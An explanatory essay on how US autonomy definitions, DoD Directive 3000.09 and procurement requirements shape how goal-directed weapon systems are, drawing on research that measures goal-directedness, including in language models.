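# How military definitions of autonomy and procurement requirements shape the goal-directedness of weapon systems

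## What goal-directedness means for a weapon, and how a requirement produces it

Military autonomy is the ability of a weapon or vehicle to carry out tasks without a person directing each step. Armed forces define it in directives and doctrine, and they buy machines against written requirements for what a system must do before the government will accept it. These documents largely determine what a weapon pursues after launch, how freely it can choose its means, and what makes it stop.

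Goal-directed behaviour varies a great deal between weapons. Suppose a pilot picks out an enemy aircraft and fires a homing missile at it. The missile steers itself the whole way, correcting its course many times a second, but it has one target and a short flight, and if it misses it has nothing further to do. Now suppose a commander sends a drone to clear an area of air defences without giving it a list of targets. The drone has to find the radars and launchers, decide which to attack first, go round those it cannot yet reach, and perhaps come back for a radar that switched off as it approached.

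The missile has a bounded task, meaning that people fix its targets, area, duration and stopping conditions before launch. Unless someone adds limits, the drone's task is close to open-ended optimization, which means pursuing an objective with a wide choice of means and no fixed limit on time, area, targets or effort.

Both weapons are goal-directed to some degree. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour is best explained by its choosing actions to bring about some outcome, including by finding new routes when the first is blocked. The missile turns when the aircraft turns, so an observer can predict the missile's path fairly well by assuming that it is heading for the aircraft. But if there is a ridge in the way, a simple homing missile flies into it, while the drone looks for a way round.

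### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) presents a formal measure based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that an observer may credit a system with a goal when doing so helps predict what the system will do. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much prediction improves when the observer assumes that the behaviour serves a given utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score.

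The analyst starts by picking out the system's decisions, what it can observe when it makes them, and the outcomes that the utility function scores. Next the analyst builds a family of model agents, one for each average score that is attainable in that setting. Each model reaches its score and is otherwise as random as possible, which is where the "maximum entropy" of the name comes from. It therefore carries no assumption beyond the goal and a certain level of competence. The analyst then looks for the model that best predicts the real system's choices, judging each model by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the system did. Last, the analyst subtracts the result that a blind guesser would get by giving every option equal odds. Over several decisions the differences add up:

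MEG = the maximum, over all the models, of the average of Σ [ ln P(action taken | what the system observed) − ln(1/n) ]

Here P is the model's probability, n is the number of options at each decision, and the average runs over the system's actual behaviour.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that starts in the middle of a small grid, with cheese to its left or right with equal probability, and heads for the cheese 80% of the time. The utility function gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best model also heads for the cheese 80% of the time, and its average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. A blind guesser gets ln(1/2), or −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that never missed would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

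Random behaviour scores zero, and so does behaviour that cannot affect the outcome. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions and the number of options in each, so a weapon that makes more decisions can provide stronger evidence of goal-directedness. Ten successive choices among four options allow a score of up to 10 × ln 4, about 13.9. However, the number of decisions depends partly on how the analyst counts them. A homing missile makes thousands if every fin movement counts as one. MacDermott and colleagues accept that the score is highly sensitive to the choice of variables, and they treat it as a measure of the evidence for goal-directedness. A low score may only mean that the analyst looked at the wrong outcome.

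The measure also has a property that sounds odd at first. A system that reliably brings about the worst outcome scores as high as one that reliably brings about the best. A weapon that always steered away from hospitals would be as goal-directed with respect to hospitals as one that always hit them, because neither pattern is likely to arise by accident. (Giving the score a minus sign for worse-than-random results would separate the two, as the paper points out.)

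Two small experiments tested the measure in a simulated grid of four squares by ten, where an agent tries to reach a goal in one corner while wind pushes it towards a cliff. In the first, the researchers made the agent's behaviour more random, and its score fell towards zero, as it should. In the second, they tested agents that played perfectly and enlarged the goal from one square to four. The score fell again, because success is weaker evidence that an agent is aiming at a goal when many ways of behaving would achieve it. But the score stayed high when the algorithm searched for the utility function that best fitted the behaviour. The agent was heading for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the official one predicted its path better. A weapon's documented objective could likewise differ from the objective that best predicts what it does.

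Nobody can compute this number for a weapon from combat footage and sales material alone, because the calculation requires the ability to run different policies in the weapon's environment. It may also be intractable in complicated settings. The result describes behaviour only under the conditions in which the analyst measured it, so a score from a test range may not hold in a war.

Later work has tried to separate goal-directedness from skill. A system may fail because it did not pursue the goal or because it could not reach it, and a measure based on success alone confuses the two. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore defined goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and scored it as a fraction:

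goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of capability − random result)

The models had to build one tall tower or two equal ones from three to five blocks, and in some tasks they first took noisy measurements of each block. Separate tests of each skill provided an estimate of what a full effort would have achieved. If random stacking gives a tower of 15 cm, a model's measuring skill would allow 17 cm, and the model builds one of 16 cm, it scores 0.5 because its tower is halfway between the two.

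Most of the models scored below 1. They were tested in March and April 2025 and are now well out of date. The models typically measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger job than when it was the whole job. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro took one reading per block and went ahead, even though its output included a note that it should probably take more. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat. To test persistence, the researchers made a half-built tower collapse and checked whether the model started again. Models with higher main scores were generally more likely to rebuild, though the Gemini models were exceptions.

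*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests an agent in altered surroundings and with several goals at once, then probes its internal activations for information about the goal. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally hard, and with intermediate goals it had to reach before the final one. Harder tasks affected it, as did goal-like cues that were irrelevant to the task. A military decoy is roughly that kind of cue, although the experiment involved no weapons.

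None of these measures captures the difference between the missile and the drone. A missile that never misses would score at or near the maximum on both formulas, and so might a drone that hunts radars across a whole province. The formulas measure how closely behaviour fits a goal. Someone has to write down separately how broad the weapon's goal is and what limits its pursuit of that goal.

### Levels of autonomy

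For decades engineers and officials described such machines by level. The best-known scale, from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), has ten levels. In a GSAW (2020) briefing's paraphrase, the human performs the entire task at level 1. At level 2 the computer offers options, at level 3 it also suggests one, and at level 4 it selects an action, which the human may or may not perform. At the remaining levels the computer also carries out the action, and at level 10 it can do so without a human.

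Designers had tended to give each task wholly to a person or wholly to a machine, and the scale was useful because it described options in between. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), an experimental study of a control task, presents intermediate levels as a way to keep operators involved so that they lose less awareness of the situation.

Problems arose when the US military began treating higher levels on the scale as goals. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by a panel of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense, reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of levels and recommended that the department stop using levels. The Board thought that people had misread Sheridan, whose levels described how a human and a machine were interacting at a given moment in a mission. A single vehicle can be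 at several levels at once, since it may hold its course unaided while a person studies the camera picture and decides whether to fire, and the mixture changes between take-off and landing. Programmes that aimed for a level concentrated on the computer and neglected the people working with it. According to the Board, this produced brittle machines that needed extra staff whenever something unforeseen happened.

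The Board proposed that designers, instead of using levels of autonomy, examine which people in the chain of command each function serves, how the division of work shifts over the mission, and what the designer gives up for each gain. One such trade-off is between following a plan efficiently and being able to notice that the plan no longer holds.

This describes human-machine teamwork better, and its account of mission planning mentions setting bounds on the machine's actions, but it is still mainly about how functions are divided between human and machine. So is the US definition of an autonomous weapon system, which is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

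Scales that record who performs each function do not measure how widely a machine searches or how long it persists, so they can leave out most of what matters about an objective. A land mine that explodes when a vehicle presses on it belongs near the top of the ten-level scale, beside the drone that clears an area of air defences, because no person approves the explosion. Yet the mine has one response to one stimulus and never looks for another way to hit a vehicle. Planning software that searches thousands of combinations of targets, routes and weapons for the plan that does most damage, then recommends it to an officer, is at level 3. The officer's approval is a real check, but the software may search more widely than the drone ever does.

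### From a stated need to an acceptance test

Much of a weapon's objective is set in writing years before anyone launches it. For US forces, acquisition starts with the requirements process, which "tells the rest of the system what to buy" (Inside Government Contracts, *JCIDS Rewired*, 2025). That process begins when an armed service states a need, which is something it has to be able to do and cannot.

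Officials then turn the need into key performance parameters, which are measurable capabilities that the system must reach to be accepted. According to AcqNotes' *Key Performance Parameter*, a reference page on acquisition, each parameter must also be testable, and its threshold is the minimum acceptable value given cost, schedule and technology. The objective value is the level the service would like. An example in a briefing from NDIA, a US defence industry association, includes a mission (tracking and locating a high-value target), a measure (timely delivery of data that forces can act on) and the conditions under which the measure applies.

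The government puts the requirement's numbers in a solicitation, its invitation to bid, along with the factors officials will use to compare bids. Companies design to those numbers, and the government checks the product against them in the acceptance test.

Two imaginary requirements for the drone show how this affects its behaviour. The first is to fly to twelve listed sites and strike the radar at each. A programmer can meet it with a fixed route and a homing sensor, and if a site is empty, the drone goes on to the next. The second is to disable 80% of the radars in an area 50 km square within three hours, with their positions unknown and communications jammed. No fixed route will reliably achieve this, so the engineers need some means of searching, ranking and re-planning. They might write a set of rules, have a planning program maximize the number of disabled radars, or train the software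 in simulation with that number as its reward. The second requirement need not mention autonomy or goals, but most designs that lack them would fail to meet it.

Whether the requirement produces a machine that can search depends largely on the test conditions. If the testers always put the radars in the same places, a script will pass the second test as easily as the first, and the government will have bought a machine that only looks as if it can search.

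If a requirement sets a threshold, such as disabling 80% of the radars, a drone that meets it earns no further credit for disabling more. If officials instead rank the bidders by how many radars each drone disables, every further radar counts, which encourages open-ended optimization. A requirement can also shape the design through what it omits. If no parameter covers how quickly the drone breaks off an attack, or whether it stays inside the area, a company that spends money and weight on a dependable way of stopping gains nothing over a rival that does not. DARPA's CODE programme, which asked for drones that could keep working when communications failed, is a real case of a requirement that rewards persistence.

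Acceptance testing can also encourage goal-directedness. The Defense Science Board described the traditional method as repeating a test, measuring the response and comparing it with a written specification. At US test ranges of the period, staff often aborted a test when a vehicle left its scripted path, and in many cases the safety system damaged or destroyed the vehicle. For autonomous systems, the Board wanted testers to judge instead whether the machine meets its mission goals, and to let it adapt its plans in ways that nobody can fix beforehand. This is hard to fault as engineering advice, since a machine that must cope with surprises should be tested with them. But it means that an unscripted route, which would count as a deviation in a specification test, may be the reason a machine passes. The Board recognised this, and it also wanted models that could predict the machine's decisions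 and quantify the uncertainty.

Not every capability of a weapon system comes from a requirement. The Board reported that, as of 2012, no unmanned autonomous system had formally completed operational testing before it was fielded. The military put prototypes into service for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and troops found uses for them that the requirements did not cover and the engineers had not anticipated. That experience led to the arming of surveillance drones, which the Board called essentially a revolutionary capability. The Board also urged the services to buy autonomy software separately from the vehicle, so that any contractor could upgrade it. A software update could then give a vehicle behaviours it did not have when it passed its test.

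The US process changed in 2025. For 22 years the services had sent their requirement documents through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), a series of reviews at the Joint Staff. The *JCIDS Manual* (2015) included detailed guides to the mandatory key performance parameters. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon on 20 August to dismantle the system within 120 days. Under the Office of the Secretary of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), a memorandum dated 7 November, each service now determines its own requirements. The joint council that used to validate them ranks "Key Operational Problems" once a year, a new engineering office experiments with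 industry on solutions, and a budget reserve helps pay for those that work. The memorandum also calls for the services to give acquisition officials more freedom to trade performance for speed or lower cost.

In interim guidance, the Air Force (2026) described its new process as a move from "pre-conceived solutions" to defining operational problems. The process uses new documents such as the Mission Needs Statement and the System Attribute Requirements Document.

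An operational problem states an objective and leaves industry to choose the means. A company can respond with a tightly bounded machine, or it can leave the choice of means to the software. The new freedom to trade performance could also have opposite effects, since an office short of time might drop either an ambitious search function or the work on a dependable way of stopping. So far the reform has changed who writes the requirements and how fast they move. Its effect on how weapons behave will depend on what the services put in the new documents.

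### Five questions to ask of a weapon

Asking five questions about a weapon and the texts behind it can recover what a level leaves out. The table gives the answers for the two weapons described at the start, taking the commander's order to the drone as given, with no limits added.

| Question | Homing missile | Drone sent to clear an area |
|---|---|---|
| Who fixes the objective? | The pilot, who picks one aircraft | The commander names an effect; the drone picks the targets |
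| How wide is the choice of means? | Steering only | Route, order of attack, timing, when to search again |
| What limits apply to time, area and target? | One target, and the length of the flight | Fuel and weapons aboard; the order names an area but nothing keeps the drone inside it |
| What happens when the link is lost? | Nothing changes, if the seeker needs no link | Unstated |
| What ends the attack? | Impact, or a miss | Unstated, short of running out of fuel, weapons or targets |

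A person can choose an individual target, a class of targets, or only a result such as a cleared area, and each step leaves the machine more to identify for itself. The machine also has more routes to its goal when it has more means to choose from. A drone that can change its height, wait for a radar to switch on again or call in a second drone has more ways past an obstacle than one that can only steer, and its designers will have foreseen a smaller share of them.

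Limits on time, area and target hold even when the machine's judgement is poor, provided they do not depend on that judgement. A timer is therefore more reliable than a rule against attacking ambulances, which is only as good as the software's ability to recognize one. Some limits are physical and do not need to be written. A small battery limits a mission effectively, but that limit loosens if a later model carries a larger one.

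Lost-link behaviour is what an uncrewed system is designed to do when communications with its operator fail. In war, it determines whether the system can attack after people lose the ability to intervene. The Defense Science Board listed automatic return to base after a loss of communications among the proven functions that the US military was underusing. A drone designed to return can attack only while the link works, whereas one designed to carry on without it is controlled only by what people decided before launch.

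Termination can mean the end of an engagement (one use of force against one target) or the end of the whole mission. The missile's attack ends both at once. The drone can finish with one radar and move on to the next, so it may keep pursuing its objective and searching for other targets after a command or built-in condition stops an engagement.

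## DoD Directive 3000.09: what counts as autonomous and what must end an attack

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 contains the main US rules on which weapons may pick their own targets and what must end an attack. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed the first version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced it in January 2023 because the Pentagon must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the rewrite, described the changes as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", the news site Breaking Defense reported. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered another revision, but no newer text had become public by early December.

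Much of the wording stayed the same, but a few small changes affect what a weapon may do once it is out of contact with its operator. Some of these changes attracted little comment.

### Selecting and engaging a target

Under both versions, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone activates it, it can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. Selecting means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. The glossary does not define engagement itself, but its entry for "unintended engagement" begins with the use of force against persons or objects, so engaging a target evidently means using force against it.

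A weapon that only steers or navigates for itself is not autonomous under the directive. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022), by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives the example of hypersonic missiles. A Pentagon official had talked of using AI to improve how such missiles fly, which has no bearing on the directive. A weapon also does not need machine learning to count as autonomous. Israel's Harpy, a decades-old drone, circles an area for up to nine hours, compares the radar signals it picks up with a stored library, and dives on the source of any match.

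A semi-autonomous weapon system is one meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. As long as a person makes that selection, the system itself may find, track and identify potential targets, alert the operator to them, rank the selected targets, determine when to fire and home in on them.

The 2012 text used the phrase "specific target group" without defining it. The 2023 text defines it as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or flight of aircraft, not a general class of targets or a particular model of tank. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, called this the most significant clarification in the new text (*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, 2023). Under the 2012 text, a programme office could have argued that all enemy tanks of one model were a specific target group, and that a drone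 hunting them was only semi-autonomous.

The directive lists fire-and-forget missiles as an example of semi-autonomous weapons, provided that crews use tactics and procedures to make it as likely as possible that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The classification therefore depends partly on how people use the missile. A missile fired at a lone warship in open sea will almost certainly go for that warship, but the same missile fired into a crowded strait may home in on a merchant vessel.

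A drone sent to attack a particular vehicle, such as a truck that an operator picked out on video, is also semi-autonomous because a person selected the individual target. The drone may search for hours, plan its own route, wait outside a tunnel and approach again from another side. It has many more ways to reach its target than the missile does, but it belongs to the same category. But if the software can tell only that a vehicle is a white pickup, the drone is in practice searching for any white pickup, and its makers would struggle to maintain that it attacks only the one the operator chose.

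Under the US definition, a drone sent to attack any vehicle of a given type is autonomous, because the operator specifies only the type and the drone selects the individual vehicle. This applies even to a crude drone that flies in a straight line and dives on the first match. The classification depends on who selects the target, so a weapon's pursuit of that target can become much more open-ended without the weapon being reclassified.

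Noah Tan describes a harder case in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. Tan doubts that the drones are then allowed to hunt for individual tanks, since this arguably breaks the link with the original human decision, and he would like the Pentagon to settle the question. The answer depends largely on whether the drones can distinguish those tanks from others. If they can, they are still attacking the group that a person selected. If they can recognize only the model, they are now attacking a type of tank rather than a particular formation.

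The definition also depends on how users intend to operate a weapon, so two identical machines can fall into different categories. The Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole attack by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to engage, and on that basis Just Security says the armed forces using the Altius operate it as a semi-autonomous weapon. But the 2023 text exempts a weapon from senior review as semi-autonomous only if it has no mode in which its users intend it to work autonomously. An autonomous mode that users mean to keep for emergencies would rule out this exemption. It is less clear whether a capability that is in the software but that nobody plans to switch on would also rule it out.

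### What the directive leaves out

The directive does not cover cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides manually (by laser or wire, for example), mines, unexploded ordnance, or systems that are not weapon systems. The 2023 version added the last of these exclusions. The US rules on autonomous weapons therefore do not apply to the land mine, which ranked high on the ten-level scale of autonomy.

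Horowitz explained in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) that the directive excludes cyberspace systems because other policies already governed them and the department saw no need to add them. The exclusion still leaves a large gap with respect to goal-directedness, because a program that spreads through a network and picks which machines to disable could have a very wide choice of means, and the directive's limits on time and area would not apply to it.

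The directive doesn't cover an unarmed surveillance drone, however freely it searches. The drone comes under the rules when someone arms it. The US military acquired its first armed drones in roughly this way, by adding weapons to surveillance drones. In a review of the 2023 text with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, Human Rights Watch accepted that the new rules on modified weapons could be a response to criticism of that episode. It also pointed out that the directive binds only the Department of Defense, not the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones.

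Horowitz told reporters that the directive does not cover the science and technology phase, meaning laboratory work, early prototypes and field experiments. According to Breaking Defense, even the most advanced US programmes for autonomous weapons were still in that phase in early 2023.

### Appropriate levels of human judgment

Both versions require autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase does not specify when a person must act or what the person must do. A 2018 US government white paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), described "appropriate" as a flexible term because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. The Congressional Research Service adds that the standard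 requires broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control.

A commander could therefore meet the requirement by checking what else is in a particular valley and then deciding to send the drone that hunts one type of vehicle there for an hour, without anyone having to approve each strike.

Officials have often described the policy as stricter than it is. In 2021 an army colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements said that Pentagon policy required a person to authorize each engagement at some point. Allen replied in the CSIS article that the colonel was "simply wrong" and that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy. A defence official made the same mistake in June 2026, saying in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator "has always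 been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". Neither version of the directive contains such a rule. Both define an autonomous weapon as one that can attack without further involvement from an operator, and then set out how such a weapon can be approved.

### Senior review

Unless it is exempt, an autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Two of them are the same each time, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. Formal development begins at a set milestone in large programmes and after the preliminary design review in others. Fielding means putting a weapon into operational use by any route, including as a prototype,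 so a service cannot avoid the second approval by calling a deployed weapon an experiment.

The 2012 text listed eleven things for the officials to check across the two stages, and the 2023 text lists fourteen. Before development they check, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgment and that the plan for using the weapon accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding they check the test results, the training and the legal review, and whether engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

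Four kinds of use are exempt from these approvals, though not from the rest of the directive.

| Use | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | Exempt, with a condition on lost communications for those on uncrewed platforms | Exempt if the weapon has no autonomous mode |
| Supervised local defence of crewed bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks | Exempt, if the weapon does not select people as targets | Exempt for targets that are equipment; the weapon may be elsewhere on a network |
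| Supervised defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles | Needed review | Exempt for targets that are equipment |
| Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some jamming | Exempt | Exempt |

"Supervised" here means that the weapon is designed to let operators intervene and end engagements before unacceptable damage occurs. The usual examples are the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems, which can fire automatically at a mass of incoming missiles.

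The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is the loosest. As Scharre noticed, it lacks the condition that the weapon be for local defence against sudden or massed attacks. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work", because almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could be there to defend the drone. He imagined a robot dog that carries supplies and has an automatic cannon. If it wandered near enemy tanks it could fight them without any senior official having approved it, provided that it did not target people. (Tanks, as Breaking Defense added, usually have people in them.)

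Breaking Defense concluded that a networked defensive weapon may still fire if the network goes down and no supervisor is on site. A close reading of the directive makes this doubtful, because operators of a supervised weapon must be able to stop it even when it fails, and the glossary lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure. If operators can stop a weapon only over a network that an enemy can jam, the case for classifying it as supervised is weak, and without that status it loses the exemption.

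An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so substantially that it falls outside what the officials approved. A software update that turns a semi-autonomous drone into an autonomous one also needs review. In 2022 Allen warned that the process could become impossible if every retraining of a machine-learning model restarted it. The 2023 text avoids this by requiring a new review only when a system changes "substantially", but does not define the word. A longer list of targets would surely count. A retrained model that looks for the same tanks but responds differently to doubtful ones is harder to judge. It would at least be tested further, because the directive requires this for any change after the initial operational tests.

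The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Under the 2012 directive, the senior officials had to request a waiver together and could not ask to waive the legal review. Now any one of them can make the request, and the waiver paragraph no longer makes an exception for the legal review. The services must still carry out legal reviews of all these weapons, because a separate paragraph requires them and the waiver does not cover that paragraph. The waiver also does not cover the general design policy, including the rule on ending attacks. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress must now receive notice of any waiver, and an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029.

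### The termination clause

The 2012 directive required a weapon to complete engagements in a timeframe consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators. If it could not, it had to terminate them or "seek" additional operator input before continuing. The 2023 version adds limits on geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", and replaces "seek" with "obtain".

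Suppose a commander gives the radar-hunting drone two hours and an area 50 km square. Near the end of the two hours it starts towards a radar, but a headwind prevents it from arriving in time. While the link works, the drone can break off or get an operator's permission to go on. Under the 2012 wording, someone could have made the strained argument that a drone that sent a request and got no reply had sought input and could carry on. The current wording requires the drone to "obtain" input, so if it cannot reach an operator, it must end the engagement.

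The clause applies when the weapon cannot finish an attack as people intended, and losing the communications link does not by itself trigger it. If jamming cuts the link after twenty minutes, the drone may still be able to attack as intended. It has an hour and forty minutes left and its whole area to operate in, and it can keep attacking radars as long as each attack stays within those limits.

The clause also governs individual engagements, not whole missions. If a mobile radar leaves the area, the drone has to end its attack on that radar, but it can attack another one inside. The clause sets no maximum number of engagements and does not specify whether the drone flies home, circles or lands after an engagement ends. The time limit can be read in two ways. If the commander's two hours cover all the attacks, none may continue after that. If the limit applies to each attack separately, say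 ten minutes from selection to impact, a drone with enough fuel could make one permissible attack after another for days.

Scharre concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are "unbounded in time and geography". That seems right, and even Human Rights Watch welcomed the geographic limit. But the bounds are whatever commanders and operators intend, and they could intend a whole province for a week. The area limit also works only if the drone can determine its position. A drone that has lost satellite navigation may leave its area without detecting that it has, though it can still track time.

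The department expects testing, training and doctrine to provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons will comply with the clause. The 2012 text used the word "ensure", and Scharre calls the new wording a softer requirement. The senior officials check a design against the clause when they approve it for development. Their checklist for approving a weapon for fielding has no matching item, although they have test results by then.

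The department relies mainly on people to stop a whole mission. Designers must give operators clear procedures for deactivating a weapon's functions. The 2023 text also incorporates one of the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. Operators need a working link to the weapon to disengage or deactivate it from a distance.

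Under the 2023 definition of "failure", minimizing failures means reducing the likelihood and consequences of unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives. It does not mean seeking the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". In procurement, safety therefore becomes a threshold. Once a weapon reaches the acceptable level of risk, this definition gives its makers no reason to sacrifice any of the mission to lower the risk further. The directive contains no figure for acceptable risk and leaves the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds.

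### The missing sentence on lost communications

The 2012 text also required developers to design semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms so that, if communications degraded or failed, the system would not select and engage targets that an authorized operator had not already selected. The drone chasing one named truck could finish its attack after losing contact, but it could not switch to a different truck.

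The 2023 text omits this sentence, and no other sentence in it serves the same purpose. Scharre's commentary, which covers only the changes Scharre thought most significant, does not mention the deletion. Human Rights Watch criticized other revisions but not this one.

The department may have removed a safeguard. The old sentence dealt with one specific failure, and a tester could check compliance by cutting the communications link and watching what the drone did. It also applied to weapons that no senior official would otherwise examine.

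But the sentence may have become redundant. A drone that picks a new target after losing contact can select and engage targets without an operator, so it is an autonomous weapon by definition. The 2023 exemption for semi-autonomous weapons excludes anything with an autonomous mode, so the drone goes to senior review. The result in 2012 was much the same, because the sentence was a condition for exemption, not an outright ban. A weapon that failed the condition needed approval from senior officials, who were free to give it.

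The redundancy argument is convincing for a drone designed to keep searching for targets without a link, but less so for accidents. Suppose a drone loses both the link and the truck, and its software locks on to the nearest similar vehicle, which nobody planned. The 2012 sentence covered such a drone because it was a rule about design. The 2023 exemption depends on intent, so the drone stays exempt because nobody intended an autonomous mode. Under general rules, the service must still test the drone against realistic countermeasures and minimize failures, including those caused by degraded communications. But these rules are less exact than the old one and don't require senior review. The deletion therefore seems to have removed a real, if narrow, protection.

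Neither version places this restriction on a weapon approved as autonomous. Once officials have cleared a drone to find and attack vehicles of a certain type, it can do so with or without a communications link, as long as it complies with the termination clause.

### Critics and defenders

Human Rights Watch mainly objects that the directive prohibits nothing. The group wants states to ban weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control, as well as autonomous weapons that target people. Under the directive, an autonomous weapon meant to attack people cannot use the exemptions for defensive systems, but it can still win approval through senior review or receive a waiver. Human Rights Watch also complains that nobody has defined an "appropriate level" of human judgment or established who decides it. The directive partly settles who decides, since senior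 officials must verify that each weapon they review allows for that level of judgment, but it gives them no way to measure it.

Two of Human Rights Watch's complaints about wording are weaker. The group criticizes the deletion of several references to "control". A Pentagon official replied that the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment. The deleted phrases concerned loss of control of the weapon, in a few places specifically to unauthorized parties. The 2023 text still has rules against interference by such parties, and its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still requires "operator control" over the selection of targets. The group also fears that an "unintended engagement" no longer includes incidental damage, because the definition now refers to force "against" unintended targets rather than force "resulting in damage" to them. However, both versions also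 include unacceptable collateral damage.

The directive's defenders largely accept that it bans no weapon, but think critics who complain about this misunderstand its purpose. *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn, 2023) argues that the directive neither prohibits nor permits any specific type of system, and only identifies those that need extra scrutiny. Human Rights Watch had called the 2012 version the world's first moratorium on fully autonomous weapons, but according to Kahn, the group mistook an ordinary ten-year expiry date for a temporary ban. Some Pentagon leaders made a similar error and treated the review as a barrier to developing such weapons at all. Kahn goes too far in writing that the 2012 version placed no restrictions on development or use, because officials could refuse approval and a weapon that could not end its engagements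 on time did not meet the policy.

Both sides agree that the revision makes approval easier to obtain, since programme managers now have a flow chart, an advisory working group and an office to apply to. Whether the review restrains anyone depends on what officials approve and refuse, and too little of that is public for outsiders to judge. A spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to undergo senior review. In August 2023 an official said that the process had started, but the department would not discuss any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the department as still "largely unforthcoming" in June 2026.

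### Is targeting software a weapon system?

The directive's definitions suit a weapon that carries its own sensor, computer and warhead, but armed forces increasingly separate these parts. A single software system gathers reports from many sensors and proposes or assigns targets, which drones or missiles elsewhere then attack. In March 2026 the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System, software for intelligence and targeting, a formal program.

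In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande report that decision and argue that such software can itself be an autonomous weapon system. They point out that the directive's definition depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. Software that chooses targets and decides when and what to strike is selecting and engaging targets as the directive uses those terms, and they expect it will soon do so without a human operator. They would therefore define an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or is the software commanding one.

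Their case is strongest where no person acts between the software and the weapon. Suppose a program picks a vehicle and sends its position to a missile, which flies there and hits it. The missile is not semi-autonomous here, because an operator has to select the target and the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person. The program selected the target and the missile used the force, so together they clearly select and engage. But if officials review them as separate purchases, each may appear to fall outside the definition, and the program might even qualify for the exclusion of systems that are not weapon systems. The directive refers readers to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms for the meaning of "weapon system" rather than supplying its own definition to prevent this.

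If an officer approves each target, the attack would still count as semi-autonomous under the proposed definition because a person has intervened, however widely the software searched. Bondar and Mande also write that the directive would cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction. That is much broader than their own definition. It could include software that only plans flights or passes on sensor data, and senior officials could not scrutinize all of that software as closely as they do a new weapon.

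Tan, writing in Just Security, is more cautious. Tan recommends updating the definitions rather than overhauling them, and leaves open how they should treat targeting software. Scale AI has described AI agents that would plan, test and execute multistep actions while working alongside commanders, and Tan finds it unclear how the definitions would classify them. Tan also suggests that most of the autonomy may in future lie in a network of connected platforms, which would challenge any policy that starts from the individual weapon.

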